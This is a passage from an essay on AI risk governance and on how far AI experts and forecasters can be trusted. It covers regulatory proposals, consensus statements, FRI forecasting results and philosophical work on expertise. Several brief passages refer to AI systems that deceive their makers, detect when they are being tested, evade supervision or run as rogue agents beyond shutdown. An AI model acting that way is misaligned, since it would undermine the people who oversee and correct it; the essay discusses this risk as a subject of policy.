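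A second group wants binding law. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants developers, before they build a system, to show "someone who can say no" that they can control it, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. This amounts to licensing, because developers would need permission before building, not just an audit.

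Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes proposals of both kinds in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with cosponsors from both parties, would set uniform national rules for testing and auditing models. In November, cosponsor Lori Trahan outlined changes that would let states keep stricter laws and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would go much further, requiring AI companies to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

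The case for binding law rests largely on distrust of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the voluntary White House accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. A Lawfare essay from the time of President Biden's executive order on AI argued that the law must govern how companies develop and release the most powerful models, as well as how people use them.

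Narayanan and Kapoor reject that last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that the danger of a general-purpose model depends mostly on where and how people use it, so the best defences are there too. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, for example through better cybersecurity. They oppose confining powerful models to a few approved developers, because such limits become harder to enforce as training costs fall and leave society dependent on a handful of companies whose failures would affect everyone at once.

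Several legal scholars also favour rules that start from the harm. One of them, in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, would start with the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, equality and physical safety, and derive duties that apply across technologies. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone is accountable for them. They compare a city's error-prone chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner is responsible for its mistakes. A system that ranks emergency-room patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an accountable owner. Foxes have no owner but do little damage, so people mostly tolerate them. Wolves were both dangerous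 and beyond human control, and medieval England set out to eliminate them.

The Washington Post's editorial board would rely on lawsuits alone. It argues that AI models are products and that ruinous damages already deter companies from making dangerous ones. The columnist Ezra Klein replied in the New York Times that punishing those responsible won't help if AI runs amok. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* summarises both articles. Klein's reply is strong for extinction, after which nobody could sue, and for any disaster that costs more than the company is worth. It is weaker for the harms that make up most court cases, where the victims survive and the company can pay.

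The fourth position opposes special limits on the most advanced models. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, concluded that only a few of 28 common worries about AI require AI-specific regulation. A study from the free-market R Street Institute (2023) called a global regulator unwise and a pause futile, because many countries would not take part. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI, argued against Tegmark in the debate. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contrasts Tegmark's precaution with Ball's emphasis on experimentation, competition and practical obstacles. The strongest reason for this position is that a limit does immediate harm, such as delayed medicines or lost business, while its benefit depends on a danger that may never arise and on the cooperation of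 foreign governments.

Both Ball's side and Narayanan and Kapoor's would oppose a licensing bill, but they differ over what the government should do instead. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favor requires public money and active regulators in many sectors, which a defender of free experimentation may also regard as a burden.

### What the companies want

Company executives have also taken positions, but they stand to gain or lose from the rules they discuss. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower development in both the US and China. Altman and Elon Musk quickly expressed support, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, which attributes such statements partly to real concern and partly to financial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which is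 easier if their products seem powerful, and a slower race would suit companies that struggle to finance and build data centres.

The reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the AI laws of New York and Illinois, and that a federal law modelled on these would therefore meet less resistance from industry. But a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is strict enough, since companies are most likely to support rules they can easily comply with. This is true even if their executives are sincere about the danger.

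### Why a risk estimate does not settle a policy

To judge a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the risk, which can't be inferred from the current level of risk. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if nothing changes. They agree that an American pause would cut this to 5% if China paused too, but raise it to 12% if China carried on, because less careful developers would take the lead. The first adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that China would pause, so she estimates that an American pause would reduce the risk to 6.4% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 12%). The second adviser thinks the chance is only 20%, so he estimates that it would increase the risk to 10.6%.

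With these invented numbers, a pause makes the world safer only if the chance that China follows is above two in seven, or about 29%. A computer scientist has no special ability to estimate that chance. The example also leaves out the benefits of AI, which the advisers might value differently.

Real experts divide in much the same way. Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, while Hubinger publicly agreed with him about it but didn't resign. Coxon says Anthropic believes it must build the technology itself because nobody else will act responsibly. The company made a similar argument this year when it dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks. It said less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate could consider this argument either prudent or self-serving.

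People who share a forecast also disagree about enforcement. Joseph, the Berkman Klein Center's chief AI scientist, thinks AI agents may not remain under humanity's collective control. Many people who share that view want to prevent such agents from existing, but Joseph plans for coexistence with them. He explains in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that to stop a rogue agent, the authorities would have to trace the harm to it, find its hardware and the person responsible, and then force a shutdown. The agent could be running in a foreign data centre where the US has no practical power. Aguirre's rule avoids some of this difficulty because it applies before anyone builds the system, but it binds only developers within the regulator's reach.

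Aguirre's answer to the problem of China is that nobody, including the Chinese, benefits from an AI system that is out of control. This is true, but the argument works only if both governments think they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control of its systems sees an advantage in building them first, and a government that suspects its rival of thinking this way has a reason to hurry. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* acknowledges the usual counter-argument that a pause would not last because each country desperately fears falling behind the other. Chinese and American leaders therefore need to agree with Aguirre about the risk and to believe that their counterparts agree too.

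People can also accept that AI is dangerous but reject strict controls because they fear concentrating power. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the damage outlasts the fear. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might still oppose an agency that could inspect every large data centre, if she thought a future government would use it against its opponents. Licensing might also protect the biggest companies from new competitors. Jayapal's plan tries to limit that problem by barring a chartered company from owning both the computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it.

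Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) conclude in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers, that an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely its designers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A single probability of doom doesn't identify the harm or the actor. An expert who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus might want a rule requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. That rule would do little to reassure another expert who gives the same probability but fears an AI system that deceives its makers.

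People with very different estimates can also support the same rule. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" and said the situation was still controllable, but urged governments to regulate. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end humanity but wants regulation because of what people already do with it. It cites Anthropic's disclosures that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers tried to use it to make biological weapons. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus, but calls on Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents.

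Painter, who is much more worried about AI agents, asked the Senate for something similar. Disclosure has broad support because the same incident report can help a government catch a criminal, a careless company or an AI system that evades supervision. But the coalition is weaker than it looks, because its members disagree about how public the disclosure should be. The Korea Times wants it to be confidential, while Painter wants the public to know more, and legislators drafting a bill would have to choose between the two.

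### Three attempts to find agreement

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, surveyed experts to look for agreement, and published the results as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices that companies trying to build human-level AI might adopt, and the average response to each was agreement. For several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits, 98% agreed at least somewhat.

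Selection probably explains part of this agreement, because the researchers chose whom to invite and people who already worked on AI safety and governance had good reason to answer. The format may explain more, because respondents could agree with 50 desirable practices one at a time without saying which they would give up to get the others. Above all, the statements were about what companies should do. An expert could want every company to hire auditors and still oppose a law that forces them to, so near-unanimity here is weak evidence that experts agree on what governments should do.

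The newest and largest of the three attempts is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the result of a two-day scientific meeting on AI safety that Singapore hosted in May 2026. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, staff of several government safety institutes, academics and campaigners. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers to anything. The organisers sent a draft to all participants and to a steering committee of 14, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, and revised it over several rounds of comments, but Casper and Mindermann don't mention a vote.

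The contributors agreed on a fairly specific list of what researchers should study. It includes safety tests that still work when a model can detect it is being tested, studies of how much AI helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, for example that an agent should have no more access than it needs and that people must be able to interrupt it.

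The document deliberately avoids taking positions on policy. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and it excludes research on AI policy. It comes closest to a political demand when it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them, but it does not say which law should provide these. It lists defining clear red lines for AI that undermines human control as a research priority, which suggests that the contributors have not yet agreed where the lines are.

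The document's limited scope, rather than vagueness, explains the agreement on research. Tegmark could endorse the list alongside employees of companies whose most ambitious work he would ban, because more safety research is useful whether or not there is a ban. The document also aims to attract investment in AI safety research, which people in that field would be expected to support. The choice of participants also matters. Seven contributors give the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, and LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor are not among the contributors.

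A smaller exercise in 2025 is more informative because it brought opponents together. Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. They joined Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay had become the best-known case against that picture, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that researchers have not solved the alignment problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial, and that governments need the capacity to track what happens inside the industry.

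Choosing like-minded participants cannot explain this agreement. Some of it depends on general wording, since "transparency" could mean a published summary or an inspector with access to everything. Some of it is also conditional, since the two sides agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if systems far more capable than today's arrived soon, but disagreed about whether that was likely. Even so, the agreement is the best evidence that experts with opposed forecasts can support the same first steps. It does not support a pause or a licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose in their essay.

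### Where specialists still divide

Scholars at Brookings, a Washington think tank, disagree with some of the campaigners about which danger should come first. A 2025 Brookings essay advised policymakers and AI researchers to spend most of their time and energy on risks more urgent than the existential one, but called it crucial that policymakers understand that risk. The question was still open in September 2026, when a Brookings discussion titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* considered whether existential fears overshadow immediate threats. One of the speakers, Elham Tabassi, had contributed to the Singapore document, but its research priorities do not answer that question or the one in the discussion's title.

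Specialists who want AI companies to face outside checks also disagree about who should carry them out. At a Harvard panel in September, Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said that evaluations nobody has validated or audited are "just a marketing stunt". Avijit Ghosh, who researches AI policy at Hugging Face, agreed that evaluation needs to improve but warned against giving the job to a closed list of approved organisations. If society allowed only 20 bodies to evaluate models, he said, it would probably miss problems that members of the public could report. To get companies to respond, he suggested that the government might free them from liability if they fix a reported problem within 60 days (Harvard Gazette, *Who's in charge here?*, 2026).

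Ghosh's bargain would weaken the threat of lawsuits that the Washington Post's editors rely on, and his open system, in which anyone can send in a bug report, fits poorly with licensing. A regulator who blocks a product worth billions of dollars has to defend the decision in court, and will want evidence from evaluators whose competence a judge would accept. Who counts as a qualified evaluator therefore matters more when the law gives evaluations more power.

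## Who is an expert on AI risk, and how accurate have experts been?

A regulator can test an evaluator by giving her a model with a known fault and seeing whether she finds it, but no such test exists for someone who claims to know whether AI will wipe out humanity. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skills to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be wrong about the main question. Hinton and LeCun both qualify in the weaker sense. They can't both be largely right about extinction, so at most one of them is an expert on it in the stronger sense, and nobody can yet tell which, if either, is.

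### What each group knows

Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems learn, which methods have worked and where today's models fail. Few have studied how viruses spread, how armies control their weapons or how governments react in an emergency, all of which matter when estimating the risk of extinction. The profession is also broad, so someone who improves the software in robot arms may never have thought about an AI system that resists shutdown.

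AI safety researchers know the arguments about AI risk and the relevant experiments best. But many chose the work because they already believed in the danger, so their agreement partly reflects who chose the field. Their technical knowledge is also in dispute. Commenting on an Astral Codex Ten blog post about FRI's 2022 tournament, a self-described participant complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. That is one anonymous opinion, but Field's survey found a slight difference in the same direction.

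Superforecasters are good at turning scattered information into a probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI's paper on its standing panel, cites a study in which they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. Superforecasters usually know much less about AI than AI researchers do. Another commenter on the blog believed that FRI had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. He recalled a member of his group who thought humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world.

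Economists, historians and other social scientists know how earlier technologies spread and how companies and governments adapted to them. That knowledge is very useful if AI resembles those technologies, but no one can find out whether it does by studying electricity.

The economist Tyler Cowen proposes national security specialists as a fifth group of experts. In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, he writes that they deal with dangerous threats all the time and study how destructive acts spread through a society. He asks how many of them have resigned to warn the world about AI, and says he has not seen a flood of protests. Their silence is some evidence against the case for AI risk, since they are not naive about danger, but it would be better evidence if many of them had examined that case closely. Their experience also comes mostly from human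 enemies, who need food and can be deterred, and experts disagree about whether an AI system would be a similar opponent.

### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as hybridized a question, and because it is about the future, researchers have no physical record of the event to examine.

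Epistemic trespassing is passing judgment in a field where one lacks an expert's evidence or skills. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effect. Most trespassing is less obvious. An expert uses only her own field's methods to answer a hybridized question, one that draws on more than one field, and doesn't notice that she needs other methods too.

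People on both sides of the AI dispute accuse their opponents of speaking outside their expertise. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and attribute the lack of urgency to a lack of education. They criticise Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who thinks the future is too uncertain for such worries. They argue that building current systems doesn't teach someone about the safety of future ones. Cowen in effect makes the opposite accusation, that people who know about computers are making claims about how societies break down. He adds that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom.

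Both accusations can be true. When Hinton told Congress that it had about a year to act, he was judging how fast institutions work as well as how fast AI improves. When LeCun called the recent incidents totally preventable, he was judging computer security, a different specialty from deep learning. Cowen, an economist, has given opinions on what intelligence can and can't do.

Ballantyne's principle is that experts who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defence. The first of the three defences he considers is that they know the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is why Ballantyne feels free to ignore astrologers. The sceptics who regard AI safety research in much the same way would have to learn a good deal about it before they could reasonably dismiss it. The second defence is that they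 have conclusive evidence from their own field, which neither side has in the debate over AI risk. The third is that their skills carry over to the new field.

Psychologists have studied whether skills carry over to new situations. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys fired an air gun at an underwater target, and some of them first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. The principle helped them because light bends the same way at every depth. Superforecasters who rely on past rates of change, and safety researchers who reason from what evolution did to large mammals, also apply principles, but they don't know whether those principles still hold for an AI system more capable than any human.

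In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because if safety researchers draw the boundary around their own work, nearly every sceptic becomes a trespasser by definition. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, defend trespassing in more cases than most philosophers do, provided that trespassers know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. By that standard, an AI researcher may give a probability of extinction, but she should be able to explain what virologists and security specialists think of the steps in her scenario that fall within their fields.

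Ballantyne's principle counts against both Yampolskiy's 99% estimate and LeCun's near-zero one, but it doesn't determine where between them a more modest expert's estimate should fall. He suggests that experts can also answer narrower questions, or make conditional claims such as "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". A machine-learning researcher could estimate how likely a certain training method is to produce a deceptive model and leave the consequences to others. That would be more reliable than most of what experts say in interviews, but a legislator who wanted an overall estimate would have to combine the narrower answers herself.

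### What a layperson can go by

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two rival experts when she has no opinion she trusts about their subject. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. Another philosopher, Anderson, gives more detailed criteria in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), intended for anyone with a high-school education and web access. They worked well when she tested them on climate change.

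When two experts disagree, a novice usually can't judge their arguments directly, because the premises are technical and disputed. Goldman thinks she can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to, this suggests that the first knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick and smooth answers, since a trained debater can produce those without knowing the subject. Anderson has a similar test. She imagines an evolution denier who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the evidence.

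The test identifies cranks, but the leading people on both sides of the AI dispute pass it, as did both groups in FRI's 2023 project. A novice can't tell from who replies how far to trust theoretical arguments or which past cases to compare with AI.

Counting experts seems easier, but a second expert adds weight only if she is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose that experts X and Y both believe a claim H. A novice who learns this should multiply her odds on H by

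[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

If the novice starts at even odds, and X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false, X's opinion moves her to 3 to 1, or 75%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, she moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if Y copies X, Y would agree whether or not H is true, so the novice should stay at 75%. A thousand more people copying X would add nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

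Nobody knows how independent the opinions on AI risk are. Many worried researchers have read the same few authors, and many sceptics have read a different set. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post who took part in FRI's tournament as a biology expert admitted to going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. If many respondents to large surveys do something similar, 1,500 answers contain far fewer than 1,500 separate judgments. Adding more answers also doesn't help if everyone in the group is unreliable. Goldman says he would not trust creationists more than evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists.

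Anderson ranks credentials on an eight-rung ladder, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field, who hold major prizes such as the Nobel. She would give much more weight to the top three rungs. If the relevant field is machine learning, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio are all on the top rung, so the ladder doesn't rank any of them above the others. If the field is AI safety, LeCun is several rungs lower, below specialists few people have heard of. A layperson must therefore know which field the question belongs to before using the ladder, and Smith says this is what people disagree about.

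Anderson would also give less credibility to people who avoid peer review, withhold their data, or go to the press before making their case to other experts. This would disqualify almost everyone in the AI debate, because the best-known arguments on both sides are in essays, interviews and testimony. Academic journals are slow compared with AI progress, and AI companies withhold much of the evidence, partly for commercial reasons and partly because details of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals. Anderson's criterion works better for judging a company that refuses to let outsiders examine an incident than for judging a professor who writes a blog.

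Anderson's last set of criteria concerns whether trustworthy experts agree. For climate change, she could point to a 2004 literature review in which 75% of papers accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Experts have no such agreement about AI risk, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment in that case. Citizens can follow this advice, but governments would still have to decide whether to permit the next model.

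### Interests on both sides

Financial interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover about an expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This could happen without any researcher lying, because a financial interest can influence what people look for and find convincing.

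It's obvious which conclusion a sponsor wants about a drug, but less so with AI risk, because an AI company wants its products to seem both safe and powerful. Researchers at these companies depend on them for pay, and often for access to the most advanced models. This could make them play down the danger to protect the business, or play it up because their own safety team needs a budget. When Hubinger of Anthropic says the risk is above 10%, an outsider who knows only that Anthropic employs him can't tell whether to adjust his estimate up or down.

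LeCun's interest is clearer, because fear of AI could lead to rules that burden his new company. He may still be right, and his reasons deserve an answer on their merits. Independent safety researchers have an interest too, since their grants and careers depend on other people believing that the danger is real. One Astral Codex Ten commenter wrote that people who study existential risk for a living expect more catastrophes than superforecasters do because they either entered the field expecting a catastrophe or now need the income. Those who entered for the first reason are sincere, but their agreement is less informative because they already held the view when they joined.

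Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI safety can't be a significant scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all safety researchers lost their jobs. Humanity would be better off, but the researchers may still have an interest in keeping their jobs. A better reply is that there is far more money on the other side. The whole machine-learning profession gains when governments allow AI to grow quickly, and Goldman thinks such a shared bias is especially hard for a novice to detect, because every expert she might ask for a second opinion has it too.

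People who speak against their own interests, as Hinton and Coxon did when they resigned, are more credible because there is less reason to doubt their sincerity. But sincere people can be wrong, and those who resign are a small and unusual group. The researchers who quietly stayed may have been less worried, or may have needed the income.

Superforecasters have the least obvious stake in the answer. A government that ignored everyone with a stake would have to rely mainly on them and would lose the advice of nearly everyone who has worked on the most advanced models. It would do better to keep listening to company researchers but give more weight to findings that outsiders can reproduce than to the researchers' personal estimates.

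### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Goldman suspects that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can predict it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right evidently knows something, even if no layperson understands how she does it.

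Experts on human affairs have a much worse forecasting record than astronomers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political specialists over about two decades. On average, the specialists did little better than chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, concludes more generally that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also describes specialists as often poor forecasters in their own area, and notes that the average of many people's predictions is often more accurate.

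Early forecasts of AI progress were not much better. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on the subject from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The site's forecasts narrowly beat chance and were less accurate than usual, despite prize money. However, some questions were poor measures of AI progress. Prieto mentions one about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

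The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament, because the same people gave both short-term forecasts and estimates of extinction risk. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four were about how well AI systems would do on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

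| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who also gave lower estimates of extinction risk, were further off. These four results don't settle the argument in favor of the more worried experts. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of the results, so they are closer to one test than to four.

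The groups of participants were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

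FRI also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's accuracy results therefore don't help readers choose between high and low estimates of extinction risk.

These results only partly support Mizrahi's pessimism. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its bottom 3%, so the experts and superforecasters clearly had some relevant knowledge. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

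According to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts and superforecasters on its panel predicted in spring 2026 that AI would have a larger impact than they had predicted nine months earlier. Some experts go further and believe that AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If they are right, the formula that extends the current trend will stop working too.

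Predictions of when AI will match humans are harder to score, because the predicted date keeps changing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives researchers' median answer as 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the AI Impacts survey of 2023. It leaves open whether researchers changed their answer because of recent progress or because of an old habit of predicting such AI in 15 to 25 years. Only the 2023 answer fits that habit, so the change was probably at least partly a response to progress.

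### Why accuracy about capabilities is weak evidence about catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, whether it will have dangerous goals, whether people can contain it and whether anyone would survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic gives superhuman AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 0.2% chance of then causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.1%. A worried researcher puts the two numbers at 90% and 25%, which gives 22.5%. If rapid progress persuades the sceptic to accept the 90%, her estimate rises only to 0.18%, and the researcher's is still 125 times higher. In FRI's 2023 project, the sceptical and worried groups agreed that AI would very probably surpass humans by 2100, but this did little to bring their estimates of catastrophe together.

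People can also agree on what a model can do but disagree about the consequences. METR (2025) worked with FRI on a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to consider several hypothetical test results and predict how much AI progress would speed up and how this would affect society. METR commissioned the survey because people still disagreed significantly about what better measurements of AI's research abilities implied. Some thought that AI able to automate its own development would transform the economy, and others doubted it.

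Catastrophe forecasts can't build up a track record either. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% by 2100 and another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread it evenly over the remaining years. The first then puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at about 1.4%, and the second at about 0.014%. Both expect a decade without catastrophe, so such a decade would hardly count against either forecast. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognised this problem before the tournament began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes feedback on accuracy in this field as slow, finds few good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome, and concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly. Tetlock is best known for such tournaments, so he had no reason to understate what they can do.

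A good short-term record may be misleading. The no-change formula did well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well until something changes abruptly, and the worried side believes that AI will cause such a change. The scores are consistent with that belief, but also with the sceptics' answer that people have predicted abrupt changes many times and have usually been wrong.

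FRI's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularized concern about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have misjudged the speed of AI progress again, and there will be more reason to prefer the experts' predicted dates. It would still be as hard as it is now to check whether the chance of extinction was closer to the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

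## Does disagreement undermine experts' claim to be believed?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction, so we can't use track records to decide which AI experts to believe. Some philosophers also treat lasting disagreement as a reason to trust experts less. Reiss (2019) made this case against economists and other social scientists in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*. His main target was Brennan's epistocracy, but his conclusion also covers expert advisers and committees, because he rejects any attempt to strengthen the role of experts in society.

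### Reiss's argument

Brennan compares good political judgement to the skill of a pilot or a plumber. Reiss thinks the comparison fails. A pilot and her passengers share an overriding goal, to arrive safely, and pilots know how to achieve it. In politics, people have many conflicting goals and often disagree about what a goal means. For example, Reiss asks whether equality is greater in a society where everyone except a party elite is poor or in a richer one with very uneven incomes. Even people who agree on a precise goal may not know which policy would achieve it.

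Reiss blames ignorance about which policies work on the social sciences, which in his view contain no uncontroversial knowledge. This ignorance bears on whether to believe the experts, while conflicts between goals mostly bear on who should decide. His main example is free trade, which Brennan says economists support whatever their politics. Reiss replies that only mainstream economists agree. Ha-Joon Chang, who works outside the mainstream, argues that nearly all of today's rich countries grew rich through protectionism and subsidies. Nobody can settle the matter by counting only the real experts, because each school of economics has its own journals and conferences and doubts that the others have much to contribute.

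Reiss expects such disagreements to last, partly because they involve values. In David Ricardo's model of trade, England specialises in cloth and Portugal in wine, and total output rises, but English winemakers lose their livelihoods. An economist who calls this a benefit has judged that the extra output outweighs the winemakers' loss. Findings also depend on the time and place, whether the economist looks at the short or long run, which alternative policy she uses as a comparison, and how she measures success.

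Social scientists also lack shared standards of evidence. Brennan cites estimates that immigration restrictions cost the world about as much as its current economic output. Reiss points out that these estimates come from only four models, two of which assume that migrants are inherently as productive as everyone else. The economist Paul Collier, who also considers social and cultural effects, concludes that many Western countries have reached or passed the best level of immigration.

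Reiss accepts that social science contains facts. He calls a fact "feeble" if it answers one fully specified question under one set of values, and "robust" if it still holds when some of the question's details or the values change. It would be a feeble fact that a certain tariff cut raised Britain's output over five years, on a certain measure, and a robust one that free trade makes countries richer. Because governments act in new circumstances, they need robust facts, but those are the facts economists dispute. Even an economist who knew exactly how free trade affected England and Portugal in the nineteenth century would still have to decide which of them modern Turkey resembles.

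### Two replies

Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, restates the argument in four steps:

1. Every supposed fact of social science is open to dispute.
2. If so, nobody can pick out a group of voters who know more than others about what matters in politics.
3. A state that can't pick out such a group can't run an epistocracy.
4. Therefore, no state can run an epistocracy.

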